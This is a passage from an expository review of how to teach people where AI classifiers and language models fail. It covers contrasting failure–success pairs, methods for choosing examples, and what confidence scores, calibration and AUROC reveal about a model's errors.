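Some evidence also supports grouping examples in this way. In *Learning Relational Categories through Guided Comparisons*, people learned to sort images by how the objects in them were related, while earlier images stayed on display. When the display separated these earlier images by category, the proportion of problems that people failed to learn fell by 53% on average. A tool could similarly put failures on one side of the screen and successes on the other. However, each problem in the study had a rule that fitted every image, and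 a model's failures may not follow any rule.

### Learning a subject and learning a model's rule

The teachers in these experiments knew the principle they wanted to teach, so they could choose cases that differed in the right way and explain the principle afterwards. The baseball classifier's user may have no such teacher, and it may be impossible to describe the classifier accurately in one sentence.

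The classifier's failures may also have different causes. It might miss one glove because there is no grass and another because the photograph is blurred. A user who compares these two failures may find a similarity that has nothing to do with either error.

Prior knowledge is also less reliable for understanding a model. A psychology student's knowledge of memory will often help them understand an experiment on it, but a user's knowledge of baseball suggests that bats and gloves matter, and the missed glove contradicts that hypothesis.

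The user has one advantage over the psychology student, who would have to run a new experiment to test a new prediction. The user can write down a prediction for a new photograph, run the classifier and have the answer in seconds, as often as they like.

If a tool can diagnose its own errors, research on teaching suggests that it might do better to let users compare the cases before showing them the diagnosis. In Alfieri and colleagues' analysis, comparing cases had an effect of 1.18 when learners were given the principle afterwards and 0.37 when they were given it beforehand. Three of the seven experiments with the principle afterwards are Schwartz and Bransford's, so the higher figure depends heavily on one research team. In *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) drew a similar conclusion from two studies of adolescents learning physics.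 They found that telling students the concepts before they work on problems can undermine their learning of the underlying structure.

### Contrasts for wrong sales forecasts

Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, used contrast to explain the errors of a model that predicted monthly sales for the stores of Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer. The regression model outputs a number instead of a class, so nearly every prediction is a little wrong. They called an error large if it was greater than Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1), where a quarter of all errors are below Q1 and three quarters are below Q3. About 4% of the predictions had large errors.

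Their method is called Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions, or MC-BRP. For each large error, it works like this:

1. It picks out the five features of the store that matter most to the prediction, such as advertising costs and floor area.
2. It replaces one of these features with a random value from the range that is normal for stores with reasonable predictions. It does this 10,000 times for each feature.
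3. It runs the model on every altered version and keeps those whose prediction is close enough to the store's actual sales.
4. From these versions, it calculates a "reasonable range" for each feature, which is the average plus or minus one standard deviation. It also works out whether predicted sales rise or fall as the feature increases.

The user sees the results in a table. In one example, the store's advertising costs were 18,161, above the reasonable range of 8,290 to 15,322. The store was also above the range on the other four features, which suggests that the model made a large error because the store was unusually big and busy.

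The reasonable predictions weaken that hypothesis. Lucic and colleagues found that all five features were out of range for 48% of the large errors, but also for 24% of the reasonable predictions. Because large errors are rare, these figures imply that only about 8% of the predictions with all five features out of range had a large error. Having all five out of range roughly doubles the risk, but the model still does well on most such stores.

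Altering the store also creates a problem, because the method compares the new prediction with the original store's sales, and a store with half the floor area would probably sell less. The ranges therefore show which inputs would move the prediction closer to the original figure, not where the model is accurate. The baseball photographs avoid this problem because a glove pasted onto grass is still a glove.

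Lucic and colleagues tested MC-BRP with 75 people from the company and the University of Amsterdam. They showed its explanations to 44 people and no explanations to the other 31. The 44 were asked twice to guess, from a store's features and the explanation, whether the model would make a large error. Each time, 84.1% were right. They were then asked how to change a store's features to get a reasonable prediction, and 75% answered correctly.

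The other 31 did not get these questions, because people in a preliminary test had found them confusing without the explanation. It is therefore unclear how much the explanations helped. Participants could also answer by checking whether the store's values fell within the ranges in front of them. The scores show that most people could use the table, but not that they had learned anything they could apply without it.

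People who saw the explanations agreed more strongly than the other group that they understood why the model made large errors. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the model or in whether they would support using it. Lucic and colleagues recruited one group after the other instead of assigning people at random, although the two groups had similar attitudes at the start.

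People do not always rate contrasts so favourably. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople to rate six kinds of explanation for automated decisions, such as a refused loan. One kind compared the applicant with someone who had received the opposite decision, which resembles a failure–success pair. Overall, the contrastive explanations were neither the most popular nor the easiest to understand, and ratings varied with the situation and the person. Such ratings are a poor guide to learning, however, because people may learn from an explanation they dislike, or feel they understand one that taught them nothing.

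### Contrasts with the user's likely answer

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, measured people's decision-making skills after they saw contrastive explanations. Their AI system recommended physical exercises. A second model predicted what an average person would choose in the same case, and the explanation covered only the differences between the two choices. An ordinary explanation would list every reason for the AI's choice, including those the person already knew.

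The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. One group had no AI, and another got ordinary explanations. The other three saw the AI's choice contrasted with the predicted human choice, a random choice, or the choice the participant had just made.

People who saw the contrast with the predicted human choice improved their skill at the task significantly more than people who got ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. They also learned more than people who saw a contrast with a random choice, but the difference was only marginally significant. Contrasts with the participant's actual choice worked about as well as contrasts with the predicted one, although people liked them less. The experiment covered only short-term learning.

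Buçinca and colleagues measured how well people chose exercises, which is different from how well they understood the AI. Someone could become good at choosing exercises without knowing what the system responds to or where it fails. They also contrasted two answers to the same case, whereas a failure–success pair contrasts two cases.

The result gives some reason to choose contrasting examples based on what the user already believes. The two gloves help someone who thinks the classifier relies on gloves, but a user who already suspects that the field matters would learn more from a pair that separates the grass from the chalk lines.

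## How should the pairs be chosen?

A collection like Glasgow and colleagues' baseball photographs can contain hundreds of failures and thousands of successes. Nobody can look through every pair, so a tool needs a rule for choosing which failure to show and which success to put beside it.

### The nearest success

The simplest rule starts from a failure and finds the most similar success:

1. Run the model on labelled inputs that it did not train on, and list those it gets wrong.
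2. Turn every input into an embedding.
3. For one failure *f*, consider every success *s* with the same true label. Pick the one with the smallest distance *d*(*E*(*f*), *E*(*s*)), where *E* stands for the embedding.
4. Show both inputs with their true labels and the model's labels.

For the glove in the shop window, this rule might select the small, tilted glove on the grass. Most published methods are more complicated, and none of the trials described here tested this rule by itself.

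Which pairs are chosen depends on the embedding used to compare photographs. In a classifier's own embedding, two photographs can lie close together even if a person would see no resemblance, so the pair may mean nothing to the user. A separate embedding can come closer to human judgement. For example, the model CLIP places images and text in a single embedding, so photographs with similar descriptions tend to lie close together. Two photographs paired using CLIP will probably look alike to the user, but CLIP's embedding may not capture a detail that the classifier depends on, such as a slight blur.

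Even the classifier's own embedding is only a rough guide to how it tells classes apart. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, worked with a bird classifier that was right 85.83% of the time. For each photograph, they re-ranked the species that the classifier rated most probable by how close each species' nearest training photograph was to it in the classifier's embedding. Accuracy fell to 60.20%. When they instead re-ranked the species using scores from a separate network trained to compare photographs, accuracy was 87.72%.

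The baseball system has a similar weakness. It measures distance using every number in the embedding, but the random forest may base a decision on only some of them. Two photographs can therefore be close overall and still differ in the numbers that determine the label.

The tool also has to decide which label the two inputs should share. The successes in this table are invented.

| Failure | Success with the same true label | Success with the same predicted label |
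|---|---|---|
| Glove in a shop window, labelled "not baseball" | Glove on grass, labelled "baseball" | Shoe in a shop window, labelled "not baseball" |
| Soccer match, labelled "baseball" | Soccer match, labelled "not baseball" | Baseball game, labelled "baseball" |

If the two photographs have the same true label, the classifier gave different answers to the same kind of thing, and the user looks for a difference that could explain this. If they have the same predicted label, the user looks for something they share, such as the uniforms on grass that might appear in both the soccer match and the baseball game. Students in Alfieri and colleagues' analysis learned more when they looked for similarities. This is some reason to try pairs with the same predicted label, but those students were not studying a model's errors.

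### Which failures are worth showing?

A well-matched pair is of little use if the failure was a fluke. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether a group of failures is worth teaching. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.)

- **Coverage** is the number of errors in the group divided by the number of errors overall.
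- **Error ratio** is the number of errors in the group divided by the number of correct outputs in it.

Suppose the baseball classifier mislabels 800 photographs, 160 of which show baseball equipment indoors, and correctly labels another 80 photographs of baseball equipment indoors. The group's coverage is 160/800, or 20%, and its error ratio is 160/80, or 2. A pair from this group shows the user a recurring problem.

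Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three. They applied this threshold to 4,900 school mathematics problems, leaving out one type of problem as an outlier. For the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, five types met the threshold and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one type did, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors. Most of GPT-4o's errors were therefore on types of problem it usually got right, where a general warning would often be wrong.

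### Choosing examples for a simulated user

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) choose examples by how much each should help a user decide whether to answer a question themselves or let an AI answer it.

They assume that people make this choice by recalling similar cases. The user starts with a prior rule, such as "let the AI answer when I am unsure", and each teaching example replaces that rule in the region around it. Faced with a new case *z*, the user recalls every teaching example *z*ᵢ for which

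*K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) > γᵢ

*K* measures how similar two cases are, and γᵢ is the minimum similarity at which the lesson of example *i* applies to a case. If no lesson applies, the user follows the prior rule. If several do, the user follows their vote, weighted by similarity. Mozannar and colleagues call γᵢ the radius, although a higher value shrinks the region where the lesson applies.

The best advice for each case is to rely on the AI if its error is no greater than the user's expected error. When answers are either right or wrong, this means relying on the AI where it is right and not where it is wrong, unless the user would certainly be wrong too.

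A greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time without planning ahead, then builds the lesson:

1. It starts with no teaching examples.
2. It tries each case in a labelled collection with each possible radius. At least a share α of the cases inside the region must have the same best advice.
3. It adds the example and radius that would most reduce the errors of the user and AI together.
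4. It repeats this until it has enough examples.

Users cannot see a radius, so the method shows them where the region ends by pairing the least similar case still inside it with one just outside, where the advice flips. In a sample screen, the teaching example is a question about which of two plants is native to more continents. The AI gets the inside case wrong, a question about clementines and citric acid, but correctly answers the outside case, about an aquifer in Nebraska. The sample lesson is "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers, but not on geology or geography."

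This is a failure–success pair, but a different kind from the two gloves. Both cases are about equally similar to the teaching example, but they can have little in common with each other. Clementines and aquifers, for example, differ in almost every way. The pair may help a user see how far a lesson extends, but it gives little information about what causes the errors.

### How good is the greedy choice?

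Mozannar and colleagues prove a guarantee for α = 1, where every case in a region must have the same best advice:

*L*(*D*ₘ) ≤ (1 − 1/e) *L*(*D*\*) + (1/e) *L*(∅)

*L* is the loss, which can be a count of errors. *D*ₘ is the greedy set of *m* examples, *D*\* is the best possible set, and ∅ means no teaching. Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, the greedy set achieves at least 63% of the best set's improvement. If a user would make 30 errors without teaching and 10 with the best set, they would make at most 17.4 with the greedy set.

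The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that an example helps less if the user already has others. With α below 1, the guarantee may fail. The guarantee applies only to a user who learns exactly as the theory assumes, and only to errors on the collection that supplied the examples.

In practice, the tool has to estimate the user's prior rule, which questions they tend to get wrong, and what they consider similar. Mozannar and colleagues suggest using a neural network embedding to approximate the user's sense of similarity. They tested how much imperfect knowledge of the other two matters using simulated users, with 30 teaching examples and α = 0.

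| What the algorithm knew | Accuracy below the best possible rule (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Everything about the user | 6.4 |
| Everything except the prior rule | 6.9 |
| Everything except where the user makes errors | 13.5 |
| Neither, and the user also misjudged the radius | 15.1 |
| No teaching, prior rule only | 16.7 |

Knowing the user's errors mattered far more than knowing their prior rule. In the worst case, teaching improved accuracy by less than two points.

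### The trial with 150 crowdworkers

Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on 150 crowdworkers, randomly assigned to three groups of 50. Participants answered questions by combining facts from two short passages. The best real model the researchers examined had only a few small regions of error, so they simulated an AI instead. They used a text embedding to sort the passages into 11 topic clusters, and the simulated AI was either always right or always wrong on each cluster. This made the correct lessons easy to check, but it also gave the AI the kind of tidy regions that the method is designed to find.

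The first group worked through nine teaching examples. After answering each question, participants learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the two contrasting cases, with important words highlighted, and a list of ten words typical of the region. Finally, they wrote down a lesson. The algorithm had no information about participants' prior rules or errors.

The second group's examples came from LIME, a method that estimates which words mattered most to a prediction. They also answered nine questions, got feedback, wrote lessons, and then looked at nine more examples. These participants did not see contrasting cases or typical words.

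Both groups then answered 15 new questions, eight of which the AI would get wrong. They could let the AI answer a question but could not see its answer before deciding. The third group was not taught but could see the AI's answer to each question. The scores are F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| | Mozannar and colleagues' method | LIME examples | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
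|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with correct lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | Not applicable |
| Overall F1 | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 when participants answered | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 when they let the AI answer | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

The difference in correct lessons was statistically significant. Of the 25 participants in the first group who missed the correct lesson, 14 wrote a lesson that was too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as the type of question. The other 11 wrote something incomprehensible.

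Teaching helped people recognise questions they should answer themselves, but not questions they should leave to the AI. Overall, the first group did about as well as untaught people who could see the AI's answers, which is reasonable given the advantage of seeing them.

The trial cannot show that the contrast produced the better lessons, because the selection of examples, the contrasting cases and the typical words all changed together. The typical words may have mattered most, because a correct lesson had to name a topic the AI was good or bad at, and the words for the plant example included "plants", "species" and "flowering". Someone could have written "bad at plants" from those words without looking at either contrasting case.

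Participants with correct lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group. This is only a correlation, and careful readers may have done better at both tasks. Participants with correct lessons also scored 13 points higher on the questions they answered themselves, which is consistent with that explanation. They still often let the AI answer questions it got wrong.

### Can software find and describe the failures?

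A real model's errors rarely fill whole topics. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) planted regions of good and bad performance in three datasets and tested whether four methods could recover them. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give, the greedy algorithm from 2022 scored between 0.01 and 0.04. The highest score on any dataset was only 0.17, from their new method, IntegrAI.

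IntegrAI also uses contrast to describe each region in words. A language model first reads captions from inside and outside the region and writes a description. The software then searches for counterexamples, either cases outside the region that fit the description or cases inside it that do not, and the language model revises the description. One region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description did not mention that the roads were empty, because captions mention cars only when there are some. After the software added a busy city street as a counterexample, the language model described the highway as clear, and later as "uncongested".

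Contrasting examples from outside the region seem to have helped IntegrAI only slightly on average, and the gains across all the objects tested were small compared with the margins of error. In one case, when the region contained photographs of apples, IntegrAI produced "fruit" without the outside examples and "apple" with them.

Stringham and colleagues found that comparing failures with successes could make descriptions of the failures worse. In one method, they gave a language model only another model's failures and asked what these had in common. In the other, the language model compared the failures with successes. Another model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the descriptions matched the error-prone topics the researchers already knew about. In the basic versions of the two methods, descriptions based on failures alone scored higher in six of seven tests. On GPT-3.5-turbo's errors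 in mathematics subjects, the scores were 4.47 for failures alone and 2.93 for the comparison.

One possible reason is that a topic could count as error-prone even if the model got twice as many of its questions right as wrong. Such topics would also appear among the successes, so comparing failures with successes would hide them. In the test, a language model wrote the descriptions, and people may use contrast differently.

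IntegrAI had mixed results with users. Their training combined practice, feedback, descriptions and a gallery of examples from each region. When spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, people who had the training and the AI's help were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for people who had only the AI's help. On multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, the trained group scored 74.4% and the untrained group 75.0%. As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, these scores measure how well people did the task, not how well they understood the AI.

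### Starting from what the user gets wrong

Other methods choose examples by looking for differences between how the user and the model decide. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) first breaks an image classifier's reasoning into concepts, such as colour and shape. The user labels some images, and the software estimates how much they use each concept. It then uses these estimates to simulate the user's answers, which it can compare with the classifier's.

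I-CEE then scores each image by how far a heat map lowers the simulated user's confidence in the classifier's label, and shows the highest-scoring images with their heat maps. This is based on the hypercorrection effect, a finding that people learn more from correcting a mistake they were confident about. The mistake here is the user's wrong idea of what the classifier will do. The classifier itself may have been right, so I-CEE does not specifically look for failure cases.

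Rong and colleagues compared I-CEE with Bayesian Teaching, a method that also simulates a learner but selects the same examples for everyone. They randomly assigned 100 people to one of the two methods. Participants studied 20 examples and then predicted the classifier's labels for 15 new images. With road signs, accuracy was significantly higher for I-CEE, by 11.5%. With birds, accuracy did not differ significantly overall. On the six bird images that the classifier got wrong, I-CEE's users predicted its label 46.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for Bayesian Teaching's users, but Rong and colleagues report no significance test for this difference.

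In the trial, participants first studied two of the four classes so that they would think like a simulated user the researchers had defined in advance, and I-CEE chose examples for that user. The result therefore supports choosing examples for a known misconception, but the trial did not test whether software can personalise them by working out what each person believes.

A newer method uses earlier learners' errors. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people how simple robots choose a path across a grid. One robot delivers a package, gains points at recharge stations and loses them in mud. Participants saw incorrect paths, based on previous learners' most common wrong answers, and corrected them to match what the robot would do. Correcting these paths and explaining their own reasoning appeared to help participants remember the robot's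 rules.

Those false paths contrast very closely with the correct ones because both cross the same grid, but they are not failure cases, since the robot never took them. A tool for the baseball classifier could similarly record the photographs for which earlier users wrongly predicted the classifier's output. If many of them expected it to recognise the glove in the shop window, that photograph would be a good one to start with.

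### Unusual cases and training examples

An older approach looks for unusual inputs instead of errors. In Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, prototypes are examples that represent a dataset well, and criticisms are examples that the prototypes fail to represent. Their algorithm, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes that minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much the prototypes differ from the whole dataset. Delaney and colleagues, who used the algorithm in their study of misclassified images, give its square as

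MMD² = *A* − 2*B* + *C*

*A* is the average similarity among the prototypes, *B* between the prototypes and the data, and *C* within the data. The algorithm starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the example that lowers this number most. A good prototype is therefore similar to much of the data but not too similar to the other prototypes.

For baseball, a prototype might show a batter in a full stadium, and a criticism might show a glove on a kitchen table. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) points out that MMD-critic analyses the data, not the model, so the glove would be a criticism even if the classifier labelled it correctly. *SAMOSA* (2025) reports that people in Kim and colleagues' pilot study classified most accurately when they had both prototypes and criticisms. That supports showing atypical examples beside typical ones, but it is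 not evidence about failures.

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) looks for the training examples behind a particular prediction. It estimates each example's influence, which is how much the model's error on the input would change without that example in the training data. An example supports the prediction if its influence is positive and opposes it if negative. AIDE keeps only examples with very strong influence, then favours those similar to the input and different from each other. It sorts them into four groups.

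| | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| **Supports the prediction** | Support | Support by contrast |
| **Opposes the prediction** | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

For a wrong prediction, the user sees all four kinds of example. In one case, a classifier labelled a photograph of a fish "dog". The supporting dog photographs and the opposing fish photographs all contained people, while the fish photographs that supported the prediction by contrast contained none. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the classifier associated people with dogs, and found people in other fish photographs that it had labelled "dog". To test the hypothesis properly, they would also need to know how often the classifier correctly labelled fish photographs with people in them.

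This kind of contrast could suggest a cause as well as a hypothesis, because influence links the error to the training data. However, a training example isn't necessarily a success example, because AIDE doesn't require the model to predict its assigned label.

Nematov and colleagues asked 33 volunteers to rate the explanations. Of these, 26 agreed at least somewhat that the explanation helped them understand the wrong prediction, compared with 31 for a correct prediction. All 33 said that the contrast between groups helped. The study did not compare the explanations with another method or test what the volunteers had learned.

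### Helping users check one prediction

Nguyen and colleagues use neighbours to help a user decide whether to accept a label. Many tools justify a label by showing similar training photographs from the predicted class. If a classifier mistakes an elegant tern for a Caspian tern, the user sees five Caspian terns that look much like the bird and accepts the label. Probable-class nearest neighbours (PCNN) instead shows the closest training photograph from each of the five most probable species, so the user also sees an elegant tern.

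In a test with 600 bird photographs, half of them mislabelled, 33 people saw neighbours from the predicted species and 27 saw PCNN.

| | Predicted species only | PCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |

PCNN also made people more suspicious of correct labels, but the gap between their rejection rates for wrong and correct labels grew from 13 to 29 percentage points. *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, reports a smaller overall gain in a test with dog breeds, from 63.55% to 69.21%.

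The overall gain depends on how common errors are. The bird system was actually right 88.59% of the time. If people reacted the same way at that rate, they would judge about 76% of labels correctly with PCNN and 83% with the older display. PCNN is more useful where accepting a wrong label does much more harm than doubting a correct one.

As in Lucic and colleagues' trial, people could see the explanation while they answered, so the test doesn't show whether they could have predicted the classifier's next mistake.

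## What does a low-confidence label tell the user?

A tool that shows the two gloves side by side can also print the classifier's confidence under each photograph. If the tool has the right answer, a low figure beside an error shows that the classifier only narrowly missed the glove. For most photographs outside a test collection, nobody has recorded the right answer, so the user treats a low figure as a sign that the output is probably wrong.

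### Where the number comes from

In a random forest like the baseball classifier, confidence is usually the share of trees that vote for the label. If 55 trees out of 100 vote "baseball", the confidence is 0.55. A neural network usually gives each class a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total. If the scores are 2 for "baseball", 1 for "soccer" and 0 for "basketball", the confidence in "baseball" is

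e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Softmax divides all the probability among the classes a network was trained to recognize, so a network trained only on "cat" and "dog" splits it between those two, even for a photograph of a squirrel. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) point out that traditional classifiers report high confidence on such pictures, and that engineers have built newer ones to report low confidence instead.

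A developer can get a confidence figure from a language model by reading the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer or by asking it to state a percentage, and the two figures may differ.

### A well-calibrated model can still hide its errors

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the outputs with a confidence of 80% are correct. Researchers often measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort *N* predictions into groups by confidence and calculate

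ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in group *m*, accₘ is the share of them that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means that accₘ equals confₘ in every group.

A hypothetical classifier makes 1,000 predictions, of which 900 are labeled high-confidence and 100 low-confidence. The error rate is 4% for the high-confidence predictions and 40% for the low-confidence ones.

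| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Unsure | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 924 | 76 | 1,000 |

If the average confidence is 0.97 in the confident group and 0.65 in the unsure group, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.014, which is very good calibration. Yet the low-confidence label marks only 40 of the 76 errors, along with 60 correct predictions. The other 36 errors are in the confident group. Better calibration would not fix this, because 0.96 is the correct confidence for a group in which 4% of the predictions are wrong.

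The label still helps users decide which predictions to check. An unsure prediction is ten times as likely to be wrong as a confident one, so a user who checks only the 100 unsure predictions, a tenth of the total, finds more than half of the errors.

A low-confidence label is much less useful for building failure–success pairs when the right answers are unknown. Suppose a tool randomly draws one unsure prediction and one confident prediction, and labels them a failure and a success. If the unsure one is wrong 40% of the time and the confident one is right 96% of the time, only about 38% of the pairs contain an actual failure and an actual success. In most of the others, both predictions are correct. The Scorecard allows low confidence to count as failure, so it would accept every pair.

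The label needs discrimination here, which is the ability to separate correct outputs from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

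The invented classifier's AUROC of about 0.73 is realistic, at least for language models. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROCs for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. Withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate to 5% also meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

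### How well calibrated are current models?

Language models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Their average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. The gap depended on difficulty. Most models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions, but on the hardest version of a task about predicting how long people live, their stated confidence was 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. This is a problem for anyone looking for failures, because failures are most common on hard cases, where stated confidence is most inflated.

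Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It graded them with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing every time with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than guessing. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the differences between models don't reflect calibration alone.

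Even when a model's stated probabilities are far too high, their order can be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, the average probability was 62%, but the model resolved only nine (10%). It resolved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, close to that of the invented classifier. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which may be harder than judging a finished answer.

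A tool that labels outputs "unsure" below a fixed confidence cut-off can therefore fail badly. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 placed puzzle pieces with an average confidence of 0.973, but only 53% of the placements were correct. At most 13.5% of the placements could have had a confidence below 0.8, so a label with that cut-off would have missed most of the errors. Marking the least confident tenth of the outputs would always flag some cases, but they would not necessarily be errors, because the confidence scores only weakly separated correct placements from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.644).

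### Four combinations of outcome and confidence

When the right answer is known, a label can be correct or wrong, with high or low confidence. Each of these four cases suggests a different hypothesis about how the model decides. The classifier, its counts and the photographs are all invented.

| Case | Count | Example | Hypothesis it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident success | 864 | Ordinary game, "baseball" at 0.97 | The model handles cases like this |
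| Unsure success | 60 | Batting practice in a car park, "baseball" at 0.55 | The case is near the boundary, perhaps because a usual cue is weak |
| Unsure error | 40 | Glove on a garden lawn, "not baseball" at 0.55 | Cues conflict or are missing |
| Confident error | 36 | Soccer match, "baseball" at 0.95 | The model relies on a wrong cue |

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes an image classifier that labelled photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird" with high confidence, although they contained no hummingbird. Feeders and hummingbirds presumably appeared together so often in the training photographs that a feeder alone was enough to produce the label.

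*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of error. It attributes mistakes on images with low "confusion", where networks reach high confidence early in training, to misleading cues of this sort or to wrong labels in the data. It attributes mistakes on images where several networks kept making conflicting predictions to weak or missing cues. Because an image may be mislabeled, a user should look at the photograph and check that the classifier really was wrong before building a theory on a confident error.

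Unsure successes are easy to overlook because the label is correct. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports two photographs of raccoons that a classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence, even though the animals' faces were visible. The paper takes this as a sign that the classifier relied on something else, perhaps the background. That is a guess from two pictures, but the reasoning is useful. If a hummingbird classifier relies on feeders, a feeder without a bird should produce a confident error, and a hummingbird without a feeder should produce an unsure success or a miss. Finding both gives a user stronger evidence for the feeder hypothesis than finding only one.

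Confidence can also change how strongly a failure counts against a hypothesis. The missed glove in the shop window favoured "field and uniforms" by 8 to 1. Suppose the probabilities behind those odds divide between confident and unsure misses like this:

| Result | Probability under "bats and gloves" | Probability under "field and uniforms" | Odds for "field and uniforms" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss, confidence not shown | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 to 1 |
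| Confident miss | 0.02 | 0.60 | 30 to 1 |
| Unsure miss | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.5 to 1 |

If gloves mattered to the classifier, a clearly visible glove should at least have made it less sure of "not baseball". A confident miss is hard to reconcile with that, but an unsure miss could mean that gloves count, though not enough to change the label. Confidence helps the user distinguish these cases only if it responds to the cues in question, which poor calibration makes doubtful.

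Comparing a confident error with a confident success is more useful than comparing two cases the model was unsure about. A trivial difference between the photographs is less likely to explain scores of 0.05 and 0.95 than scores of 0.49 and 0.51.

### Do people act on the label?

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested all four combinations of high or low confidence and right or wrong advice. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answers. The advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when confidence matched the outcome (high and right, or low and wrong), but by only 2 when it did not.

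Confident errors and unsure successes occur even in well-calibrated systems (the 36 and the 60 in the table), although Fregosi and colleagues call these cases "miscalibrated". In their experiment, participants were more likely to follow wrong advice when it came with high confidence. They also tended to keep a wrong answer when the correct advice came with low confidence, with an odds ratio of 6.29, compared with 0.54 when the correct advice came with high confidence. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

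The wording of a model's explanation also affects how much people trust its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to use only language models' explanations to judge how likely the models' answers were to be right. People separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. Explanations that began "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. People's judgements improved when the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

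More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily help users. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people answers to difficult medical questions, half of them wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. Participants who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the model more often, and those who saw it for each step checked less on their own. The researchers suggest that overconfident scores may partly explain why accuracy did not improve.

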